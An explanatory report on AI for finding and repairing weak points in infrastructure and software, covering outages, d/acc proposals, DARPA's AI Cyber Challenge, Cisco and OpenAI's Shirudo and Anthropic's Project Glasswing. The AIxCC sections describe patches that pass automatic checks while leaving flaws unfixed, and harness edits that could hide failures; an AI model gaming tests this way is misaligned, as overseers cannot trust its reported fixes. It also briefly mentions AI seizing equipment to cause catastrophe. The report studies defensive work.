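# Using AI to find and repair weak points in infrastructure, supply chains and democratic institutions

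## What a fragile point is, and what AI could do about it

AI can search large systems for weak points and help people repair some of them. These systems include software, water utilities, power grids, supply chains, tax codes and constitutions. Since 2023, researchers and technologists have argued for such work under several names, including defensive acceleration, societal adaptation and resilience.

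A recent air traffic control failure gives an idea of what such a search would look for. On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, according to ABC News' *FAA ground stop live updates* (2026). One newly installed router, a device that directs traffic between computer networks, had overwhelmed the agency's network from a remote site, as Richardson reported in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (2026). Radar and communications became unstable at 17 key control facilities. The agency's head later blamed a bad installation combined with a fault in a fibre-optic line, according to Funk, in *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*. Richardson put the cancellations at nearly 20,000. EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide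 Ground Stop* (2026) gives the FAA's own count for the day as about 12,462, which includes flights cancelled for other reasons.

That router was a fragile point, meaning a component, firm, rule or office whose failure or abuse would do damage far beyond itself. Neither price nor size reliably indicates whether something is a fragile point. The definition includes abuse because some fragile points do damage while working as designed, as when an official uses a lawful emergency power to stay in office.

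### Single points of failure, cascades and flaws

A single point of failure is a part with no substitute, so everything that relies on it stops when it does. A whole company can be a single point of failure. Mir (2026) describes the reliance on a few cloud providers in these terms in *Outage Chaos*, an article for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. Mir proposes antitrust law and rules that make competing services work with one another as the remedy.

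In a cascade, the failure of one part causes the parts that depend on it to fail. Microsoft suffered a cascade on 12 November 2026, the day before the FAA's trouble. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a dormant defect in Windows made the gateway servers for its email service stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions coincided that day: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. As servers dropped out, the system automatically sent their traffic elsewhere. Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026) reports that the initial loss of capacity was 14% and that more than 80% of the affected gateways failed.

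Such failures accelerate because the remaining servers take on the load of those that fail. If equal servers share a fixed amount of traffic and a fraction *f* of them drops out, each survivor carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its earlier load. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on the rest, losing half doubles it, and losing 80% multiplies it by five. Each failure therefore makes the next one more likely, unless the operator sheds traffic or has spare capacity.

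Spares do not always help, because they may share a weakness. The North Hyde substation in west London had three large transformers when one of them caught fire on 20 March 2025. The adjacent transformer soon tripped, which also disconnected the third, according to Modern Power Systems. The outage left 71,655 customers without power, and Heathrow Airport closed. Finding this weakness in advance would have required a map of the connections between the transformers, because an inventory would only have listed all three.

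Unlike both of these, a flaw does harm only if someone exploits it. It is a mistake in software, where it is usually called a vulnerability, or in a rule, such as a loophole in a tax code. A flaw may go unused for decades, and the danger depends largely on who finds it first. The categories overlap because an attacker may use a flaw to disable a single point of failure and so start a cascade.

Most large outages have involved no attacker. Whittaker (2026) makes this point in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, drawing on more than a decade of reporting on computer security, and blames old systems and underinvestment. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Searching only for exploitable flaws would therefore miss much of what breaks. But past accidents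 are a weaker guide to deliberate harm, because an attacker can choose the place and time and make several unlikely things happen at once. Whittaker recalls one attack in which a flood of junk traffic against Dyn, a company that directed users to many popular websites, made Reddit and Spotify unreachable.

### Seven steps from a map to a second test

Finding and repairing fragile points is a loop. Its steps are much the same for a computer program and a constitution, but the resources they require differ greatly.

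| Step | What it involves | Where AI can lower the cost | What depends on people, money or consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Listing the parts and what each depends on | Reading code, contracts and records, and joining them up | Owners must share data that they may regard as secret |
| Search | Looking for parts or rules whose failure or abuse would spread | Trying very many failures, inputs or readings of a text | Permission to probe a system in use |
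| Confirm | Showing that a suspected weakness is real | Reproducing it in a copy or a simulation | Physical inspection; in law, expert judgement |
| Rank | Deciding what to repair first | Estimating likelihood and damage | A choice about whose losses count |
| Repair | Designing a remedy, such as a new part or an amended rule | Drafting code or legal text | Money, spare parts, votes |
| Install | Putting the remedy in place wherever the weakness exists | Tracking which copies remain unrepaired | Staff, interruptions to service, each owner's agreement |
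| Test again | Checking that the remedy works and has done no new harm | Repeating the original search | Someone who answers for the result |

Confirmation needs its own step because searches that take little effort produce many false positives (reported weaknesses that aren't real), and someone has to spend time rejecting them. Remediation covers all the work after confirmation, until the weakness is removed everywhere it exists. In software, this usually means writing a patch (a change that removes the flaw) and getting every user to install it.

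Ranking can start from expected loss, the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one weakness has a 1% chance each year of causing a £100 million loss, and £50,000 would halve that chance. The repair saves an expected £500,000 a year, or £10 for each pound spent. Another weakness has a 20% chance each year of causing a £1 million loss, and the same sum would remove it. That repair saves an expected £200,000 a year, or £4 for each pound spent, so the rarer failure should come first. The calculation is less reliable for flaws, because their probability of causing a failure is less stable than a machine's wear rate and can jump on the day an attacker learns of them.

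The evidence that AI reduces the effort involved is clearest for finding weak points. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites several studies in which AI agents found software vulnerabilities. Some of these were zero-days, flaws that the software's maker did not yet know of or had not yet patched. The survey also mentions Big Sleep, a Google agent that reportedly helped stop an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. Bengio and colleagues see potential for repair too, by using AI to convert old, insecure code into safer forms.

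Known weaknesses tend to survive at the later steps. At North Hyde, samples had given an elevated moisture reading as early as 2018, and moisture in an insulating part of the transformer most likely caused the fire seven years later. Evison reported in *Moisture in substation bushing caused Heathrow outage* (2025) that nobody had taken action in proportion to the reading. A better detector would have added little there. Repairs can also introduce new weaknesses, as Microsoft's July fix did, and the FAA's outage began with the installation of new equipment. If AI makes searching much cheaper while repair budgets stay the same, it will probably produce a longer list of known and unrepaired weaknesses, and holding that list is dangerous.

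### Where the proposal came from

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out an early version of the idea in late 2023 in "My techno-optimism", an essay responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin was enthusiastic about technology in general but worried about superintelligent AI, and he proposed speeding up some technologies in preference to others. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) restates the idea as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that developers should favour technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone do harm, and that spread power instead of concentrating it. He thinks the two aims belong together because free institutions do best where defence is easy. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of conflict and then rule by the strongest.

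Buterin's most compelling objection, in his view, is that if AI more capable than people is only a few years away, there may be no time to build good defences, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Part of his answer is that the law could hold owners or operators of equipment liable when an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it beforehand.

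In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) focus on changing society rather than choosing technologies. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how widely it has spread. They expect controls on the models themselves to become less effective as training costs fall and more developers can build capable systems. Society can avoid a harmful use by making it harder or less worthwhile, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage afterwards. For cyberattacks on infrastructure, avoidance could mean international agreements to prosecute attackers, defence could mean using AI to find and patch vulnerabilities, and remedies include backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting a grid.

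*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, compares this with road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve but less so about its speed, since cars had been in wide use for decades by then. Bernardi and colleagues name a lack of shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination as obstacles to implementation, and note that societies took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. They offer their examples as illustrations and don't claim that any particular measure would work. They recommend, among other things, funding organisations that would "redteam" society by probing it for weaknesses as an adversary would.

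*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives a reason to begin early. Markets will eventually supply most useful AI applications, but with delays and gaps. When AI is improving quickly, a delay of even a few months can mean that a protective capability arrives after the dangerous one it is meant to counter. Builders can shorten the delay by collecting specialised data, writing performance tests and preparing institutions to adopt the tools. They can often do this without anyone else's agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous application more often requires consensus. Forethought also advises planners to revisit strategies that once needed too much labour. Its examples concern threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered pandemics and uncontrolled AI, but the point about labour also applies to reading every statute in force or tracing every supplier's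 suppliers.

By February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* had a chapter on resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's ability to withstand shocks that general-purpose AI may cause, keep essential services going, restore what was lost and change so that the next shock does less damage. They use Hurricane Sandy to show how weaknesses in one system affect another. After the storm struck New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. They find little evidence so far on how well resilience measures work against AI-related harms. They also argue that such measures are underfunded because the benefits are spread across everyone, which gives each company or agency reason to leave the expense to others.

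Measuring progress is also difficult. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose scoring countries on their susceptibility to harm and their capacity to cope with a shock and adapt in the longer term. One suggested indicator, the rate at which organisations adopt patches, comes close to measuring the installation step directly. When they tried the framework on Australia, they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience to compare the country with, and much of their data came from international rankings, which can place one country above another without showing that either is safe.

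These proposals mainly address harm that AI causes or makes worse. AI played no part in the failures of the transformer at North Hyde and the FAA's router, and a tool that could have found them in time would be worth having regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

The central dispute is whether attackers or defenders gain more from using AI to find weak points. A program that finds a flaw for a system's owner can find the same flaw for a thief or a hostile state. The attacker can stop once the flaw is confirmed, while the defender still has to repair it everywhere. Defenders' advantages include access to their own designs and the chance to search before a product goes on sale. The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack, and Bengio and colleagues regard AI's effect on it as uncertain. Some researchers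 expect growing effort on both sides to favour attackers first and defenders later, a pattern known as offensive-then-defensive scaling. Others put more weight on managed access, which gives a powerful model to vetted defenders before, or instead of, the general public.

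## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: software that finds and patches flaws by itself

Software is the area where machines have come closest to doing the whole job by themselves, from finding a flaw to testing its repair. The best-documented trial is the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health research. Entrants had to build a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds and patches flaws in other programs without human help.

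DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains why the agency held the contest. Attackers were exploiting vulnerable software in finance, public utilities and health care, while existing methods of finding and patching flaws were slow, expensive and dependent on a limited workforce. The contest used open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, because much critical infrastructure relies on it. An earlier DARPA contest, held from 2014 to 2016, had machines compete on simplified programs. This one moved to software in everyday use and gave the teams credit for language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

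### How the final worked

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in summer 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the contest's code and records in *SoK*. Several of them had competed, some on the winning team. The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, ranging from image libraries to medical software. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce the answer from its training data. Thirty-three could be anywhere in a project's code, and the other 30 were introduced in batches of changes like those developers submit for approval.

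Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

The competition scored submissions by how much developer time they would save or waste. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Correctly grouping the material about one flaw earned up to seven, and a wrong grouping could lose as many. Late submissions earned as little as half the points for prompt ones. The penalty for careless guessing was small. A system with half its submissions wrong on a task lost 6% of its score for that task.

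### From random testing to a proof

The winning entry, ATLANTIS, came from Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. The team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes how the system worked.

The search for flaws began with fuzzing, which means running a program on enormous numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code earlier inputs didn't, and varies it further. Extra checks built into the test version stop the program when it does something unsafe, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. A fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes each input to the code under test. The contest took its harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source projects. ATLANTIS ran several fuzzers at once and shared useful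 inputs among them, because each did well on different programs.

Random variation rarely satisfies strict conditions. If a program continues only when four bytes have the right values, a random guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries. Program analysis can get past some of these conditions. One method runs the program on a real input, records every condition as an equation, and solves for an input that would make the program take the other branch. Another examines the code without running it and traces which functions can lead to a sensitive operation, such as opening a file.

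ATLANTIS's language-model agents read the harness and the surrounding code, picked out suspicious places and wrote short programs to generate inputs that might reach them. This helped most where an input had to follow a complicated format or survive a transformation such as compression. When Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing by itself on the contest's flaws, it found 30 of the 40 in C, a language in which memory errors are common, but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Six of the seven finalists found between 7 and 16 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and the researchers credit most of the gain to language models. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* describes combining language models with fuzzing and code analysis as a clear trend in the field.

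A suspected flaw counted only if it came with a proof, meaning an input that made the program fail. ATLANTIS reran each candidate proof in a copy of the organisers' environment. If a code change had supposedly introduced the flaw, the system also checked that the older version did not fail on the same input. It then discarded duplicates by comparing the chain of functions active at each crash. According to Kim and colleagues' incomplete logs, the system produced 1,003 candidate proofs, of which 118 passed verification.

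### A patch and its tests

ATLANTIS passed each distinct proof to a group of patching agents built on different language models. It took the first valid patch, since speed earned points. A valid patch had to compile, withstand the input that had caused the failure and pass the project's tests. The system also rejected any patch that altered the harness, because such a change could easily have hidden the failure without fixing the flaw.

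A harmless bug shows what these checks can and can't catch. Suppose a weather station's software averages its temperature readings like this:

```python
def average(readings):
    return sum(readings) / len(readings)
```

If the sensor breaks, the list is empty, so the program divides by zero and crashes. The empty list is the proof that the flaw exists. Suppose the project has two tests. One checks that readings of 10 and 20 give 15, and the other checks that a single reading of 7 gives 7. Three candidate patches give the following results.

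| Candidate patch | Result for the empty list | Project's tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the number of readings plus one | 0, no crash | Fail: 10 and 20 now give 10 | Rejected automatically |
| Return 0 when the list is empty | 0, no crash | Pass | Accepted, but wrong |
| Return "no data" when the list is empty | "No data", no crash | Pass | Accepted and right, if the display can show it |

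With the middle patch, a station with a broken sensor reports a temperature of 0°C. The program doesn't crash, so nobody has a reason to investigate. Kim and colleagues call a patch that passes the automatic checks "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one. Agents in the contest received the full source code, the proof, the harness and the test scripts. But *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) points out that the scripts gave no further guidance about what the code was meant to do. The organisers therefore had people examine the submitted patches after the final.

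### What the seven systems achieved

Together the finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), by DARPA's corrected count. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, so some accounts, including the winner's, give lower percentages. Patches took 45 minutes on average. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024).

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these in August 2025, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

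The teams' results differed widely. The scores, patch counts and spending figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the numbers of flaws found come from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws found | Patches judged correct | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
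| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability rather than skill at finding flaws. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably stopped the second- and third-placed systems partway through. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of an error in its submission code. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching system, notes that the contest required continuous operation and warns that any part of such a system can become a single point of failure.

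DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines its best-known figure, about $152 per task, as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement on a report or a correct grouping. The same slides put total spending at $359,000, which works out to about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws patched, although the seven teams were duplicating one another's work. Team Atlanta spent about $3,300 for each patch that the judges accepted. These sums leave out two years of development and the time of the people who checked the results. They may still compare well with paying outside researchers, since DARPA notes that rewards for reporting a single bug run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands.

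### What planted flaws can measure

Planting a known number of flaws lets organisers calculate a success rate and count what the systems missed. Together, the teams found all but nine of the 63 planted flaws. The systems also found 25 real flaws, but these can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many real flaws the 24 projects contained.

That rate depends on what the organisers chose to plant. Zhang and colleagues judge that a single standard technique could find about half of the flaws. Some were there mainly to test patching, and a few were artificial back doors, marked with the word "flag", that a system only had to delete. In the tasks built on code changes, the change that introduced a planted flaw was at most 1,407 lines long, which narrowed the search considerably. Every scored project also came with a harness, while a maintainer of other software may have to write one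 first. Because a proof had to make the program fail visibly, the contest provides little evidence of how well the systems find mistakes that don't cause a visible failure, such as a rule that lets the wrong employee read a file.

According to DARPA's slides, by August 2025 the teams had patched 11 of the 12 real flaws they had found in Java projects and none of the six in C. They had done about equally well in the two languages on planted flaws. This suggests that their performance varies more between languages on real flaws, though the numbers are small.

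### How often the patches are correct

Counting every patch that passes automatic checks as correct would exaggerate what these systems can do. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws, with working proofs, to two simpler patching agents and had experts read every patch that passed the checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, produced 53 passing patches, of which 20 (38%) were wrong. The other agent, a component of ATLANTIS, produced 57, of which 26 (46%) were wrong. The two most accurate high-volume entries in the contest, from Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, had lower error rates, 16% and 21%. Systems with fewer bad patches tended to test against several proofs, fuzz the patched program again or have a language model criticise the patch.

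Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* repeated the exercise with ten combinations of agent and model available that February. Each got three attempts per flaw, with the error output after a failure. The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws. About 20% of its passing patches were wrong, which implies that roughly 11 flaws had a passing but incorrect patch and 7 had no passing patch. Claude Code had correctly fixed 33 in the earlier test. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

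The reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. The most common fault, in 55 of them, was a change to the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 treated a symptom but left the underlying bug in place, for instance by enlarging a block of memory when the mistake was a miscount. In 28, the patch added a check that was too weak. The weather station's false 0°C is an example of the first fault, and more tests would have caught it. A weak check is harder to test for, because someone has to think of the input that gets past it.

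Choosing among patches helps somewhat. When Team Atlanta had a model compare several agents' passing patches and pick one, the chosen patches matched or beat the best single agent's in almost every trial. Using more than three candidates brought no reliable gain, and choosing can't help when every candidate is wrong.

Reviewing AI-written patches now costs more than generating them. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and checking them took a person-week. An error rate of 20% may be tolerable if an expert reads each patch before release. It would be too high for installing patches automatically in a hospital or a power station, where an unnoticed change in behaviour could do more harm than the original flaw.

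### From released code to usable tools

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and it added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated them into software relevant to critical infrastructure. But more than half a year after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven systems largely unusable outside their original teams. They depended on a cloud set-up that the organisers had since shut down. ATLANTIS needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not take on a new project without its old environment. Each team had also built its system as a single unit, so nobody could combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

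Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built a common framework that runs such systems on an ordinary machine and caps their spending. It works with any of the more than 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz. They moved ATLANTIS onto it and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects, including three of high severity. This is modest but useful evidence that the techniques work outside the contest.

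Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had trouble with tools that find flaws but don't fix them. Chin and colleagues report that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, closed its reward scheme after unconfirmed AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, which processes video, objected when Google sent them valid bugs without patches. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) concludes from the company's work with security teams that searching is now easy to run in parallel, and that checking, ranking and patching have become the bottleneck. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has met the same problem on a much larger scale.

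### Blocking a flaw before the patch arrives

Even a correct patch protects nobody until operators install it. *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* (Zorz, 2026) describes a tool meant to protect systems until then. OpenAI and the network equipment maker Cisco launched Shirudo on 23 November 2026 as open-source software for Linux, the operating system that many servers run on. It puts a temporary "shield" around a flaw while the vulnerable program keeps running.

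The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes an AI agent that finds a flaw or takes one from a published report, reproduces the attack and writes a small program, called a shield, to block it. Many shields use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, confined programs inside the core of the operating system without a restart. Operators can see what a shield would have blocked before approving it for active use. Each machine checks the shield's digital signature before loading it, and the shield is removed once the real patch is in place.

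The watching period matters because an attack and a legitimate request may use the same operation. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Cisco and OpenAI test Shirudo, an AI-assisted shield for Linux* (2026) compares a shield to a sleeve clamped over a leaking pipe that keeps water flowing until a plumber can replace the damaged section.

There is a good case for such a stopgap. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimates that attackers first exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch is released. Publishing the patch can then show other attackers where to look. A shield could shorten the exposure both before and after the patch is released, but only once a defender knows of the flaw.

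So far the evidence is one controlled test. Researchers installed a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent on a running search service and then attacked the service, and the shield stopped the attack without a restart. One test is not enough to measure how often shields block legitimate requests or miss variants of an attack, and Frontier's *Cisco and OpenAI Launch Shirudo to Govern the Patch Gap at Runtime* (2026) describes the software as a pre-release version. Shields could also become weak points, since one faulty package might reach every server a company runs. The signature guards against forged shields, but catching a badly written one depends on the trial period and the operator who approves it.

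## Project Glasswing: many flaws found, few known to be repaired

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in widely used software before attackers do. It deals with real flaws instead of planted ones, on a far larger scale than DARPA's contest. By November 2026, seven months after the launch, Anthropic's models had listed nearly 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source projects, and the company knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. Part of the gap between those figures comes from how Anthropic counts and publishes its findings, though critics take it as evidence of failure.

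### How the programme grew

When Project Glasswing launched on 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. These partners were to use it for defensive work, including searching their own code for flaws. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and Nvidia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. TechInformed reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects.

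In June Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The expansion brought in more power, water, health care and communications organisations. Anthropic expected many other developers to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted defenders to adapt before then. It also planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

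On 8 October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers who sign up get regular scans, and the model's reports go straight to them without human review. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company did this because it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, observes that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, but that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have.

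### From suspicion to patch

The model first produces a candidate, which is a crash or a hypothesis about a flaw. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic's coordinated disclosure policy normally keeps details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Some maintainers ask for everything at once, and Anthropic sends them findings that no outsider has checked.

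Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of 22 May, the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidate flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 flaws of that severity to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The table below covers findings of every severity. The May figures come mainly from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

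| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers worked faster after May, but the models found candidates faster than reviewers could check them, and the number that no outside firm had reviewed grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security vendor VulnCheck, estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear its list at the rate it was then sending reports. He adds in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that many candidates may be rejected on review. The same calculation with the November figures gives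 a little over four years.

Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November. Some of the newer reports may still have been waiting for an answer, but overloaded maintainers would also cause such a drop. The share of reports known to be patched rose from 6% to 12%.

In May, Anthropic explained the low number of patches partly by timing, since most reports were still within the 90-day window. It also said it was probably missing patches released without a public notice, and its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Timing explains much less now, because the window for all 1,596 reports sent by 22 May had closed by the end of August. Even if all 629 known patches were for those reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher because Anthropic has since found duplicates among its reports.

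### Were 217 flaws repaired, or 629?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the harshest assessment. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 37,966 findings, and only 15 new fixes since September. Garrity called the result "a staggering failure".

The ledger is more limited than the dashboard. Anthropic first publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check later that the company hasn't changed the details. Once a report has gone out, the entry also shows its status and severity. The name of the project and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. Most of the 7,349 entries, all of which VulnCheck describes as public, don't yet identify the flaw or the software.

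Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, divides the entries into 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings, 193 not yet reported, 4,866 reported and 217 fixed. The reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. The ledger and the dashboard therefore seem to cover the same reports, and most of the 412 patches missing from the ledger's count are probably among the entries still marked as reported.

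Publication delays explain only some of this difference. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found the same mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By 2 November the usual 45-day publication delay had passed for all 421, yet the ledger listed only 217. Longer delays, duplicates or errors in the ledger must explain the rest. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws between the two dates, so VulnCheck's figure of 15 greatly understates the recent pace.

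The larger figure is the better estimate, but outsiders can't verify much of it. In June, the security researcher Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He also found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. If the flaw was already known, the entry is marked as withdrawn instead. The rise in duplicates from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November is therefore not a sign, as Garrity took it to be, that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

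The duplicates still took up maintainers' time, because Anthropic had already reported many of them. In October the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, according to Poireault. After it removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the November count was 3,225.

Other evidence justifies Garrity's underlying worry about delay. In September, 18 of the findings Anthropic had revealed turned out to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find a flaw while it waits for review, attackers can too.

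The confirmation rate, 94.2% in November, covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates as well as real flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. It therefore measures how often the model is right that a flaw exists, not how often a report leads to a useful repair. Poireault asked Anthropic for comment on VulnCheck's analysis but had received none when the article appeared on 11 November.

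### Repairs that the ledger leaves out

The ledger covers only Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own systems. Anthropic's May update doesn't give the total number they repaired, so the programme's overall repair rate is unknown.

Individual partners provide some evidence. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single release of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That is more than the ledger shows as fixed for all open-source projects in seven months. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. The security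 company Palo Alto Networks issued a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. The Cloudflare and Palo Alto figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

VulnCheck's own count is also higher than the ledger's. The company found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of everything published there in 2026. It considers this a low yield and notes that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. The small share is a fair argument against the grander claims made for the model. The low rate of exploitation is weaker evidence, because the programme is meant to help defenders find and patch flaws before attackers use them.

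### What counts as a false positive

The most detailed account from a maintainer comes from curl, the data-transfer program that had earlier closed its reward scheme because of unconfirmed AI-written reports. Its maintainers enrolled in OSS Scanner in late October. On 5 November they received an automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of them low severity and one medium.

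VulnCheck's article cites an early count in which the maintainers had judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six and left nine undecided. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final result for all 45. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs with no security importance, and three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

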